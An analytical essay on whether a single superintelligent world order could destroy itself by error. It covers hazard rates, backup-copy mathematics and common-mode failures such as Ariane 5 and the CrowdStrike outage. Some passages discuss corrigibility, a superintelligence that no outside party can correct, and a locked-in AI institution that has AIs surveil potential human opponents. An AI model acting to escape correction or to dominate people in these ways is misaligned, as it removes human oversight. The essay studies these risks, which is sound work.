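# Self-Inflicted Catastrophe and Fallibility in a World Run by One Superintelligence

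## What a singleton is and how it could destroy itself

In the study of humanity's long-term future, a singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was using the term by 1998. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) took it up because a singleton could arise if one AI system became so much more capable than all people and other machines that nobody could stop it. Most of what they have written concerns what such a system would do to people. A narrower question is whether the system, with no rivals and nobody outside it able to overrule it, could still wreck itself or everything it controls by mistake.

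### Bostrom's definition

According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a singleton can prevent any threats, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach, but many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart for causal contact.

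Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A friendly superintelligent machine would also qualify, provided that no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans, as would a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. He also includes cases with no ruler, such as a moral code that its followers enforce on one another so effectively that it steers the whole of society. All of these can solve coordination problems on a global scale.

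A singleton does not have to be one mind. In the mailing-list post *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) wrote that it could have a single mind or contain many independent ones, such as human minds. The later note compares it to a liberal democratic state, whose citizens pursue disparate goals, and describes a possible machine singleton that enforces a few background conditions and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would be rigid and unimaginative like a large human bureaucracy.

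That warning weakens one common objection. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), a proposal for aligning AI with human interests, claims that virtually every system under rigid top-down control creates pressure to challenge or redistribute that control, and that nature mostly favours decentralised designs. Even if this is true, it counts against rigid singletons and applies much less to a loose federation or a machine that enforces a handful of rules.

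Superintelligence is a separate idea from a singleton. In his 2014 book of that name, Bostrom defined it as any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest. The words "virtually all" exclude systems that beat people only at a bounded set of tasks, such as chess programs, as IEEE's *hyper intelligence* explains. A world dictatorship could be a singleton without being superintelligent, and several rival superintelligences could coexist without any of them being a singleton. The hard case is a singleton that is also superintelligent. The definition of superintelligence is relative to humans and sets no absolute standard of accuracy, so a machine could surpass every human physicist and still be wrong about physics that nobody has tested.

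### What one agency gains and what it gives up

Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and he argues that a good one could solve problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. The most obvious is the arms race, which is expensive even without war and could end in extinction if the weapons are powerful enough. Another is a race to colonise space, modelled by the economist Robin Hanson, in which competitors would burn up resources that all of them could have used. A singleton might also prevent the extreme inequality that would result if one state or group gained a decisive technological lead and used it against everyone else. Bostrom concedes that the winner of such a contest might itself become a singleton, but argues that one created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. Finally, a singleton could change which traits evolution favours if competition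 were pushing the population towards a future that nobody would want.

The main disadvantage of a singleton is that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation does too. Smaller units such as states can also go bad, but the rest of the civilisation may not.

A singleton also loses the outside influences that can correct a society's mistakes, and this is the more important loss for the question of self-inflicted catastrophe. If one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, competitors may overtake it, other states may invade or intervene, and some of its people may leave. Science and technology from abroad may filter in, and the example of better-run neighbours may inspire reform or revolution. None of this can happen under a bad singleton, because there are no societies outside it. Bostrom mentions, in a parenthesis, that a good singleton might deliberately keep a diversity of societies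 inside itself to reduce this hazard.

He listed other disadvantages, such as extra layers of bureaucracy and the danger of trying to create a singleton by force while strong opponents remain. He still judged it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one. His evidence was the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, nation states and international bodies, along with technologies that might help a single agency keep control. He acknowledged that other technologies, such as cryptography, might make control harder.

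Bostrom wrote about bad singletons, but the correctives he lists also work on failing states without bad intentions. A well-meaning government with a false theory of agriculture would still see people leave for neighbouring countries, and it would learn from those countries' harvests. So losing these correctives should worry someone who expects a benevolent singleton nearly as much as someone who expects a tyrannical one.

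### External checks

An external check is a party outside a system that can notice the system's errors and correct, replace or outlast the system. Bostrom's correctives all work through external checks. Competitors and invaders replace a failing state, emigrants outlast it, and foreign science or example can correct it.

It helps to be clear about what such checks do not do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a conceptual analysis of how AI could contribute to catastrophe, treats four things as needing separate explanations: the initiating failure, its spread, the failure of a protective barrier, and the loss of any realistic way to recover. Neighbours rarely prevent the initiating failure, since a country can adopt a disastrous policy whatever the rest of the world thinks of it. They matter afterwards, when a border limits the spread and the people on the far side of it can rebuild.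 A singleton might therefore make no more errors than a state does and still suffer far more from each of them. (If a catastrophe can cross any border and nothing can stop it, neighbours offer no protection either.)

A singleton has no external checks by definition. The first power in Bostrom's definition is the ability to prevent threats to its supremacy, and any party that could correct or replace it against its will would be such a threat. Another singleton in a distant galaxy might outlast it but could not send help.

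People inside the domain might be able to correct the singleton if it is corrigible, the term AI researchers use for a system that readily accepts correction and shutdown. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes the paradox that a corrigible superintelligence accepts constraints it could overcome. Perhaps it values accepting them, but then its makers must already have given it the right values. Perhaps its architecture makes escape impossible however clever it becomes, but nobody has demonstrated such an architecture at that level of capability. Or perhaps it is not capable enough to escape, but that contradicts the assumption that it is superintelligent. The paper leaves open another possibility, that the system reasons its way to accepting correction because human trust helps it govern.

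If the system accepts correction only because of its own values or reasoning, people can correct it only as long as it keeps agreeing. That would be a valuable safeguard but not an external check, because an error in the reasoning behind the agreement would remove the safeguard too. An architecture the system could not break would give people real power over it, but then the highest agency would probably be the people who control the switch, not the machine.

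A singleton with the power to correct its errors must also be able to notice them. The science fiction writer David Brin has long argued that people are poor at catching their own mistakes and depend on others to do it. In *George Orwell and the Self-Preventing Prophecy*, he credits open societies with making this possible. Brin (2025), in *AI and consciousness*, doubts that unaided humans could follow an advanced AI's decisions quickly or clearly enough to detect persuasive and possibly lethal errors. He proposes having AIs watch one another and rewarding them for exposing mistakes. Under a singleton, any such rivals would exist only because the singleton allowed them to.

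### What it could lose, and how

Even if Bostrom's first power, a singleton's ability to prevent any threat to its own existence, covers its own accidents, the singleton could fail to use that power in time. For example, it might run a disastrous experiment that it would have cancelled had it known the outcome. Bostrom also seems to have rivals in mind rather than accidents. His condition on the superintelligent machine is that no *other* entity could threaten it, and he suggests that a singleton might be perpetually stable because surveillance and other security technologies could stop internal challengers from emerging, a category that does not include the machine's own misjudgements.

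Three kinds of loss are possible, and each can happen without the others. The system may cease to exist or to function. If it only halts, the people in its domain might survive, though they would lose whatever it was running for them. The domain may be destroyed while the system survives, for example if a machine deep underground outlasts a biosphere that it has poisoned. Or the system and its domain may both survive while the system stops pursuing its original goals. This last loss would be the hardest to spot, since everything would appear to be working.

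These losses could happen in several ways. A physics experiment might create conditions that have never existed before and, if certain theories are right, start a change in empty space that spreads without limit. The system might rewrite its planning code to run faster and accidentally alter one of its goals slightly, then install the update in every copy. It might also know about a danger but misjudge its probability. For example, it might dim the sunlight to cool the planet, relying on a climate model that omits some feedback, and put the chance of a runaway freeze at one in a billion when it is one in fifty. These ways overlap, because a system that runs a fatal experiment will usually have misjudged the risk.

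The remaining route is a latent design fault, one that has been present from the start but has never shown itself. For example, the system's first programmers might have made a counter too short, so that three centuries later it overflows in every copy at the same moment. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy relies on something like this when he argues that nobody can keep a superintelligence under control for ever. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument, permanent safety would require the most complex software ever made to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more, and no one has ever kept complex software free of bugs. Yampolskiy is writing about human control of machines, but the premise applies equally to a machine that maintains itself. It proves less than it may seem to, because most bugs destroy nothing and a system only needs to be free of fatal ones. The record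 also covers only software that people have written and maintained, which may be a poor guide to what a superintelligence could manage.

The standard measure for comparing such dangers is the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. If a system has lasted five hundred years and has one chance in a thousand of destroying itself during the next century, its hazard rate is 0.1 percent per century, though that may rise or fall later. On Bostrom's account, a singleton removes the part of the hazard rate that comes from war and arms races between top-level powers. The rest comes from nature and from the system's own errors. With no external check, an error that would have been a setback for one country among many may be a catastrophe for a singleton.

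### Mistakes and unwelcome successes

All of this concerns mistakes, meaning outcomes that are bad by the system's own goals. Much of the fear about AI concerns outcomes that are bad for people but good by the system's own goals. For example, developers who want an AI to make people happy might have it measure happiness by counting smiles. The AI might then cover the planet with printed smiles and ignore the people. That would be a disaster for humanity and a mistake by the developers, but the AI would have succeeded by its own measure.

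A system that correctly puts a risk at one percent, accepts it for a gain that its goals rate highly enough, and is then unlucky has made no error of judgement, however terrible the result. A system that loses its goals by modifying itself is a harder case, because the altered system may not object to its new ones. It makes sense to judge a self-modification by the goals the system held when it made the change, so a faulty one is a mistake even if nothing that exists afterwards regrets it.

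The friendlier a singleton is, the less the distinction between a catastrophe for it and a catastrophe for people matters to people. If it cares about human welfare, a mistake that ruins its domain is also a human catastrophe. Under a singleton that doesn't care, people may have lost nearly everything before it makes its first serious error.

Writers disagree about how large this danger is. Some think a dominant AI institution could last for millions of years or more, chiefly because a digital system could store its goals exactly and keep spare copies of itself. *What is lock in* reports the physicist Jess Riedel's definition, under which an AI singleton's values are locked in if they do not change over time. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century lock in*, Holden Karnofsky finds it plausible that features of a society such as who holds power could stay fixed for billions of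 years, though he admits that his original argument was "pretty hand-wavy" and that the blog Overcoming Bias had disputed it. Others think that any mind without critics accumulates error. In *DAVID BRIN's favorite quotes*, Brin calls criticism "the only known antidote to error" because every mind is deluded to some degree and different minds have different delusions. He adds that for most of history, rulers who silenced their critics governed badly. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) goes further, claiming that minds and states hold together only against outside resistance, so a singleton would split into factions and lose both its unity and its values. Neither objection is decisive. Brin generalises from human rulers, who could not copy their minds or inspect them line by line. Palladium's essay appeals to theorems that limit what formal systems can prove about themselves, but a singleton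 might need only to be very reliable. The case for durability is also incomplete, because exact copying preserves mistaken beliefs as faithfully as goals. The danger therefore depends largely on whether a singleton can build internal checks that catch errors it would otherwise miss.

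## Survival over very long times: failure rates and backup copies

Anyone who expects a singleton to last for millions of years is making a claim about its hazard rate. A danger that hardly matters over one century can become close to certain over ten thousand centuries, depending on how quickly the rate falls.

### Why a constant hazard rate ends in ruin

Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of destroying itself in every century. Its chance of surviving t centuries is 0.99^t, and on average it lasts 10,000 years. Its chance of lasting 100,000 years is about 4 in 100,000, and the chance approaches zero over longer periods. Lowering the risk to one in a million per century raises the average lifetime to 100 million years, but the system will still eventually destroy itself.

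A system can have a chance of lasting forever only if its hazard rate falls toward zero. If the hazard is h1 in the first period, h2 in the second, and so on, the chance of surviving every period is the product (1 − h1)(1 − h2)(1 − h3)…. As long as no hazard equals one, this product is greater than zero exactly when the sum h1 + h2 + h3 + … is finite.

Eventual ruin can be certain even if the hazard falls toward zero. If the hazard in century n is 1 percent divided by n, the sum grows without limit and ruin is certain, although the chance of survival would take roughly 10^30 centuries to drop to one half. If the hazard is 1 percent divided by n squared, the sum over all future centuries is about 1.6 percent, and the system has a 98 percent chance of surviving forever. Even with the slower decline, a system would probably outlast every star now shining, so certain ruin is not always worth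 worrying about. The hazard that accumulates over the period someone cares about matters more in practice.

### State risk and step risk

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a particular condition and grows with the time spent there. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, because the chance of a collision by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029 unless somebody deflects them. Its clearest example of a step risk is the creation of advanced AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a commentary on part of the book, Bostrom judged the state risks of life before AI to be low compared with that step. A superintelligent singleton would already have passed that step, and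 its survival would depend on the remaining risks and any new ones it chose to take.

Some of a singleton's dangers would be state risks, which could strike on any day, such as asteroids, decaying hardware and latent design faults. Others would be step risks, which come from particular actions, such as running a new kind of physics experiment or moving every copy to a new architecture. Waiting does not make a step more dangerous, but the total risk grows with each new step. If a singleton kept taking new steps forever, each with at least a one-in-a-million chance of destroying it, the risks would sum to infinity and its eventual destruction would be certain. It could avoid that certainty if there were only a finite number of dangerous things to try, or if the risk per step fell fast enough.

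The two kinds of risk can also come together. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, but the weapons have remained dangerous ever since. Similarly, a singleton that installs new planning code takes one risk during the installation and another for as long as the code runs. A man-made danger may therefore remain a state risk for centuries, which complicates an inference on the EA Forum page. The page associates natural dangers with states and man-made ones with transitions, and concludes that most existential risk comes from transitions because most of it is man-made.

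### How many copies are enough

The obvious way to lower a hazard rate is redundancy, meaning spare copies or components that take over when one fails. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) calculated how many copies an entity would need to have a chance of living forever. They had in mind people who want to be immortal, but the calculation applies to anything that can rebuild itself from a surviving copy.

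Let µ be the chance that any one copy fails in a given period. If copies fail independently, all N fail in the same period with probability µ^N. If any survive, they replace the lost copies, assuming that copying is much faster than destruction. The chance of surviving forever is then the product, over all periods t, of 1 − µ^(N(t)), where N(t) is the number of copies in period t. If N(t) stops growing, the chance of losing every copy in a given period becomes constant, and eventual ruin is certain. If the entity starts with one copy and adds one each period, these chances add up to µ + µ² + µ³ + …, which is finite, so indefinite survival is possible.

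Much slower growth is also enough. If the number of copies is log_a(t), with a > 1 so that the number grows, the entity gains a copy each time its age t multiplies by a. The hazard is then µ^(log_a(t)), which equals t^(log_a(µ)). The sum of these hazards over all t is finite exactly when the exponent log_a(µ) is below −1, which requires a < 1/µ. The full condition is therefore 1 < a < 1/µ.

For a site with a 1 percent risk per century, 1/µ is 100, so a = 10 is small enough. Suppose the system starts with one site and adds a second in century 10, a third in century 100, a fourth in century 1,000 and so on. The first nine centuries contribute 9 percent to the total hazard, the next ninety contribute 0.9 percent, and the nine hundred after that contribute 0.09 percent. The total comes to 10 percent, which gives the system about a 90 percent chance of lasting forever. After a billion years it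 would need only eight sites. If it added a site only each time its age multiplied by 1,000, the total hazard would be infinite and the system would eventually fail.

Sandberg and Armstrong also show that there is no slowest schedule that works, because the entity can delay one addition in any successful schedule and still have some chance, though a smaller one, of surviving forever. They calculate that the rate of copying stays bounded, because most copying only replaces losses. Their formula seems to contain a slip, since it uses µ as the fraction of copies that survives a period, though they defined it as the fraction that fails. Correcting this leaves the rate bounded. Physics allows much faster growth than the logarithmic rate required. Copies cannot spread faster than light, and each needs some matter and energy, so their number can grow at most with the cube of time until the expansion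 of the universe puts further material out of reach.

The risk to each copy may fall over time, for example as the system learns. Sandberg and Armstrong model a risk that declines as k·t^(−α), where a larger α means a faster decline. If α is above 1, the total risk is finite and the entity has a chance of lasting for ever without backups. If α is exactly 1, it needs one backup. For slower declines, they conclude that the number of copies must still grow with the logarithm of time, though by a smaller multiple, which looks too pessimistic. If the survivors replace losses in every period, the probability that all N copies fail in the same period is proportional to t^(−αN), and the sum of these probabilities is finite when N is greater than 1/α. With α at one half, three copies would therefore be enough to give the entity a chance of lasting for ever.

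### The cap set by shared risk

All of this depends on the copies failing independently, which Sandberg and Armstrong admit is very hard to arrange. An unstable star may destroy every copy that orbits it, and a large store of backups may attract terrorists.

Backup copies can still protect the entity when their failures are partly dependent. Suppose that a fraction r of the copies always share the same fate while the rest fail independently. If r is one half, eight copies give the same protection as five independent ones. Even if the entity needed the square of the original number of copies, that number would only have to grow as the square of a logarithm, which is still extremely slow. However, survival for ever is impossible if some part of the risk to the whole population of copies never falls towards zero, because extra copies do not reduce that part.

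Engineers call the failure of several copies from one shared cause a common-mode failure. As copies are added, even a tiny shared risk soon exceeds the risk that all of them fail independently. The table below assumes that each site has a 1 percent chance per century of being destroyed on its own, and that a shared event has a one-in-a-million chance per century of destroying them all.

| Sites | Chance per century that all fail independently | Average lifetime without shared risk | Average lifetime with shared risk |
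|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-2 | 10,000 years | 10,000 years |
| 2 | 10^-4 | 1 million years | 990,000 years |
| 3 | 10^-6 | 100 million years | 50 million years |
| 5 | 10^-10 | 1 trillion years | 100 million years |
| 10 | 10^-20 | 10^22 years | 100 million years |

Without the shared risk, going from three sites to five multiplies the average lifetime by ten thousand. With it, the two extra sites only double the lifetime, and adding more can never raise the average above 100 million years. To have a better than even chance of lasting a trillion years, a system with a constant shared risk would have to keep that risk below about 7 in 100 billion per century. Experience alone could not confirm such a low rate in any reasonable time. Even a thousand centuries without a shared failure would show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.3 percent per century.

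Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared risks to dominate in reality. Some are external, and the ultimate one is that matter itself may eventually become too unstable to store information. Others come from the backup scheme, since the software that checks for lost copies may overlook a loss or restore a copy that does not work. They suggest running several independent management systems. These can also fail and need replacing, so the arrangement becomes a slowly growing tree of systems that manage other systems. They concede that implementing the tree may introduce new shared faults, and that expanding it stops helping beyond some point.

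### Digital error correction

Copies of a whole site protect against large accidents, but a system that runs for a billion years must also deal with small errors, such as a stray particle changing one bit in its memory. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) begins its case for extremely long-lived institutions with the methods computer engineers already have for handling such errors.

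The simplest way to protect stored data is to keep several copies of every bit and regularly reset them to the majority value. Suppose that each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day. A single bit would then have less than a half percent chance of lasting a billion years without a flip. With three copies and a daily reset, a bit is lost only if at least two of its copies flip on the same day. A petabyte, about 8 million billion bits, would still collect around two million errors over the billion years. With five copies, the whole petabyte would have about a 99.99 percent chance of surviving without an error. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with less extra storage.

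Computation is harder to protect, because one wrong step can spoil every later step. In the 1950s John von Neumann studied how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. The basic method is to break a calculation into small pieces, perform each piece several times on different hardware, and pass on the most common answer. The hardware that counts the votes can also fail, but the counting can be arranged so that few units are likely to be wrong at once. Each extra unit of redundancy multiplies the error rate by a fraction less than one. So if a calculation has w operations, the hardware needed to keep the overall error rate constant grows only in proportion to log(w), and the total work grows as w log(w). Going from a trillion operations to a trillion trillion doubles the logarithm, so each step needs only about twice as much redundancy.

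These results assume that errors occur independently in different pieces of hardware. Finnveden and colleagues note that this is reasonable for small hardware faults but not for a meteor that hits the whole computer. The assumption also fails for faults in the program, because every machine running the same faulty program returns the same wrong answer, which then wins the vote.

### The argument for stability over millions of years

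Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an institution that would run on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They think it could feasibly pursue almost any chosen goals for at least millions of years and perhaps for trillions. They do not claim that anybody is likely to build it, and their argument does not require superintelligence. To last that long, the institution would have to keep its goals intact, keep its systems acting on them, and avoid being destroyed.

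To preserve the goals, the institution would store whole minds. These could be emulations of human brains, if the technology exists, or AI systems that had spent a long time learning how the founders wanted them to handle difficult cases. The institution could restart a stored mind and ask it about new dilemmas, whereas nobody can ask the Bible's writers about the dilemmas that modern technology has created. Error correction would keep the data exact, and copies in many places would protect it from local accidents. The authors conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could wipe out every copy.

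Storing the goals exactly is not enough if the systems that act on them gradually come to pursue something else. The authors acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to give advanced AI the intended goals, but they expect that enough time and effort would solve the problem. They also expect that resetting, supervising and repeatedly testing the AI systems could hold off goal drift, the unintended change in what a system pursues as it learns. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate every internal source of drift that it wanted to eliminate.

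The remaining requirement is that nothing outside the institution destroys it. The paper assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, which makes it something close to a singleton. It argues that natural disasters threaten human civilisation worldwide mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun for years, and that an AI civilisation could survive this on nuclear power or stored energy. In the last 100 million years, nothing larger than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs has hit Earth. That suggests a rate of very roughly one in a million per century for impacts of that size, the same as the shared risk in the table, so being able to survive one would remove a limit on the institution's lifetime. To guard against human or machine opponents, the institution could produce enough loyal AI systems to watch everybody who might be dangerous.

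Finnveden and colleagues are confident about storage and defence against disruption, but less sure about keeping the systems loyal, since they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident of stability for millions of years on Earth, because it would be compatible with complete stagnation. Lasting billions or trillions of years would require leaving Earth before the sun destroys it, might involve meeting alien civilisations, and would depend on there being no unpleasant surprises in physics. Leaving aliens aside, they still think a trillion-year society is more likely than not to be possible, though their more cautious estimate is a probability of at least 20 percent.

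Karnofsky reaches a similar view with less confidence. He expects advanced technology to remove most past causes of social instability, including ageing, resource shortages and changes in climate, and he thinks attack by rival societies is the cause most likely to remain. He also suggests that time favours lock-in, because an open society has many chances to lock in and may never reopen once it does. But ruin is also permanent, and a society with a constant yearly chance of locking in and a constant yearly chance of destroying itself may destroy itself before it locks in. Even after locking in, it still has some yearly chance of failing.

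### Mistakes the institution makes itself

Finnveden and colleagues claim that such an institution could pursue its values "competently and faithfully" until an external source stops it or the values themselves imply that it should stop. This leaves out the possibility that it destroys itself by accident. Their section on disasters covers natural events, such as impacts, eruptions and the ageing of the sun, and their section on hostile action covers people and AI systems that do not share the institution's goals. Neither covers accidents caused by the institution's own loyal systems. For example, a research team of faithful AIs could start a fatal physical process while doing exactly what the institution wanted.

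They accept that the institution and its AI systems would sometimes make mistakes, but they argue that whenever somebody noticed one, the system could adapt to make similar mistakes less likely. This is reasonable for surveillance, which is what they are discussing, because a missed conspiracy is a warning and a serious attempt to overthrow the institution would probably take many visible steps. The argument also works for a local hazard, which destroys one site and leaves the others able to rebuild and learn. It does not work for an uncontainable hazard, which spreads through the whole domain once triggered, because nobody is left to adapt. The institution could still learn from near misses and from theory, but only if there is some sign of the danger before it strikes.

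Supervision has a similar limit. Under the proposal, AI systems would check one another's work and block any action that looks catastrophic, but a supervisor can block only the dangers it recognises. If every system in the institution accepts the same wrong theory about what an experiment will do, the supervisor will share the experimenter's mistake and approve the experiment.

The paper names cybersecurity as its main uncertainty about how much control the institution would need. It raises the possibility that some hacks could cause worldwide trouble in a sufficiently centralised world but not in a more decentralised one. This concern is about deliberate attacks, but an attacker would exploit a weakness that every part of the system shares, and an accident could trigger the same weakness. A faulty update or an unexpected input, for example, could disable all the copies at once. If centralisation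 makes a worldwide hack more likely, it probably makes a worldwide software accident more likely too, and the size of this risk might determine how long the institution lasts.

Backups can reverse only some of these failures. Karnofsky imagines a virtual environment that resets itself whenever an important feature changes. Such a reset could undo a corrupted file or a bad update if one working machine remained to run it, but it could not restore a poisoned ocean or replace the destroyed hardware that held the copies.

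The institution's strongest defence may be to do very little. If it stopped experimenting and changing its software, and kept everything else as it was, it would avoid nearly all the risks that come with taking new steps. This supports the authors' confidence that it could last millions of years on Earth more than any number of backup copies does, although latent faults would remain. It gives less support to the claim that the institution could last trillions of years because, as the authors recognise, an institution that halted technological progress too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. To last that long, it would have to develop space travel and live in places where nobody had lived before, and its total risk would depend on how well it could judge each new step before taking it.

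## Common-mode failure: why identical copies fail together

Spare copies protect a system against accidents that strike one copy at a time, such as failures from wear. A crack in one machine's bearing gives no reason to expect a crack in the next machine's. Spare copies do little against a design mistake, because every copy contains it, and the conditions that expose it in one machine usually expose it in all of them.

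Software is the extreme case, because it does not wear out and every machine running the same faulty program fails on the same input. According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, even separately written versions of a program improve reliability only to the extent that their design faults cause failures at different times.

### The beta-factor model

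In the mid-1970s Karl Fleming, who worked on the safety of nuclear reactors, proposed a simple way to put a number on shared failure. Suppose a safety system has several identical channels, any of which could do the job alone, and each channel fails with probability q when needed. The beta-factor model splits q into two parts. A fraction β of failures comes from shared causes that disable every channel at once, and the remaining failures happen independently. With three channels, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

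βq + ((1 − β)q)³

If q is 10^-3 and β is 0.05, the shared term is 5 × 10^-5 and the independent term is about 9 × 10^-10. The system fails about once in 20,000 demands, whereas it would fail once in a billion if all failures were independent. A fourth channel would make the independent term a thousand times smaller but leave the total almost unchanged. Adding channels can never make the system more than 1/β times as reliable as a single channel, which here means 20 times. Shared failures limit the average lifetime of a singleton with many backup sites in the same way.

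In the beta-factor model, β is the share of a channel's failures that come from a cause common to all channels. For hardware, engineers commonly put β between about 1 and 10 percent, depending on how well they have separated the channels. For design faults in identical software, β is close to 1. The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every channel, when a real one might disable two out of three. Engineers also have to estimate β from records of past failures. A singleton could collect such records for its pumps and computers, but not for failures that would destroy the whole system.

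### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. It carried two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement, with identical hardware and software. One unit was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup that the main computer would switch to if the first failed.

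The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to a routine carried over from Ariane 4. The routine aligned the inertial reference units before launch and kept running for 50 seconds after they entered flight mode, so that launch crews could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it, apparently because they preferred not to change software that had worked well.

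During the flight, the routine calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a number format with a maximum of 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the value became too large. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error. To limit the load on the processor, they protected only four, reasoning that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep the other three, including this one, in range.

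The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. In BTW Media's account, the two units failed 72 milliseconds apart, the backup first. The active unit then sent a diagnostic message, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The resulting forces tore off the boosters and triggered the rocket's self-destruction.

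A third identical unit would have made no difference. The Inquiry Board blamed the Ariane programme's culture of addressing only random hardware failures. If an error is random, it makes sense to shut down the affected unit and rely on the backup. Here the error came from the design, and the rule switched off two healthy units. The board thought the units could have kept supplying their best estimates.

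Testing had missed the problem because it relied on the same assumption as the design. The specification for the units left out Ariane 5's trajectory, so the supplier never tested them against it. In full-flight simulations, engineers replaced the real units with software models, partly because the units had already flown on Ariane 4. The board recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

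### The CrowdStrike update

The security company CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon that watches its customers' computers for attacks. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends out new detection rules without changing the program itself.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these rules went wrong. In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of rule whose definition listed 21 input fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. Tests did not reveal the mismatch because the 21st field always contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never looked for the missing value. The first rules sent to customers also had a wildcard there. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a specific value in the 21st field. Falcon tried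 to read past the end of the 20 inputs, and Windows crashed. Falcon loads early when a computer starts, so restarting often led to another crash. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems were caught in this loop.

CrowdStrike's validator checked each new rule before release, but it used the definition that listed 21 fields, so it repeated the mistake it was meant to catch. Falcon also did not check that the list was long enough, and the company did not release the rule in stages, which would have limited the damage.

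Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. By 29 July about 99 percent of the Windows machines with Falcon were back online, but people had to repair many of them by hand. If every controller in a singleton ran the same code and crashed in the same way, recovery would depend on people or machines that could work without those controllers.

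### Programs written separately

The obvious remedy is design diversity, which means doing the same job with separately designed systems so that they do not share faults. In 1978 the computer scientists Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed a software version called N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. The method delivers its full theoretical benefit only if the versions fail independently.

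*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The experimenters told them not to discuss the work with one another. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, the experimenters ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted reference program.

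Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99 percent of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults the experimenters found involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between the points could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of any problem are harder for everyone, and that testing may remove the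 unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. They did not blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already given the first idea a mathematical form in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x, and let E stand for the average over all inputs. One version fails with probability E[θ]. Two versions written independently both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so across all inputs the chance that both fail is

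E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The probability that two separately written programs both fail on a random input is the square of the average failure rate, which is what independence predicts, plus the variance of the failure rate across inputs. That variance is greater than zero unless every input is equally hard. For example, suppose programs never fail on 99.9 percent of inputs and fail half the time on the rest. A single program fails on 1 input in 2,000. Independence predicts that two programs will fail together on 1 input in 4 million, but they actually do so on 1 in 4,000, even though their programmers never communicated.

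Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended this theory in 1989 to versions produced by deliberately different methods, A and B. The chance that both fail is then E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B), where the covariance measures how far the same inputs are hard for both methods. The covariance can be negative. If a different tenth of a percent of inputs is hard for method B in the example, the two versions never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. Deliberate diversity can work very well in principle, but someone has to find methods with different weaknesses.

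Using different programming languages and tools may not be enough to prevent shared failures. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems that write and test code. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, AI model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the shared failures came from a geometry problem about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several coding tools.

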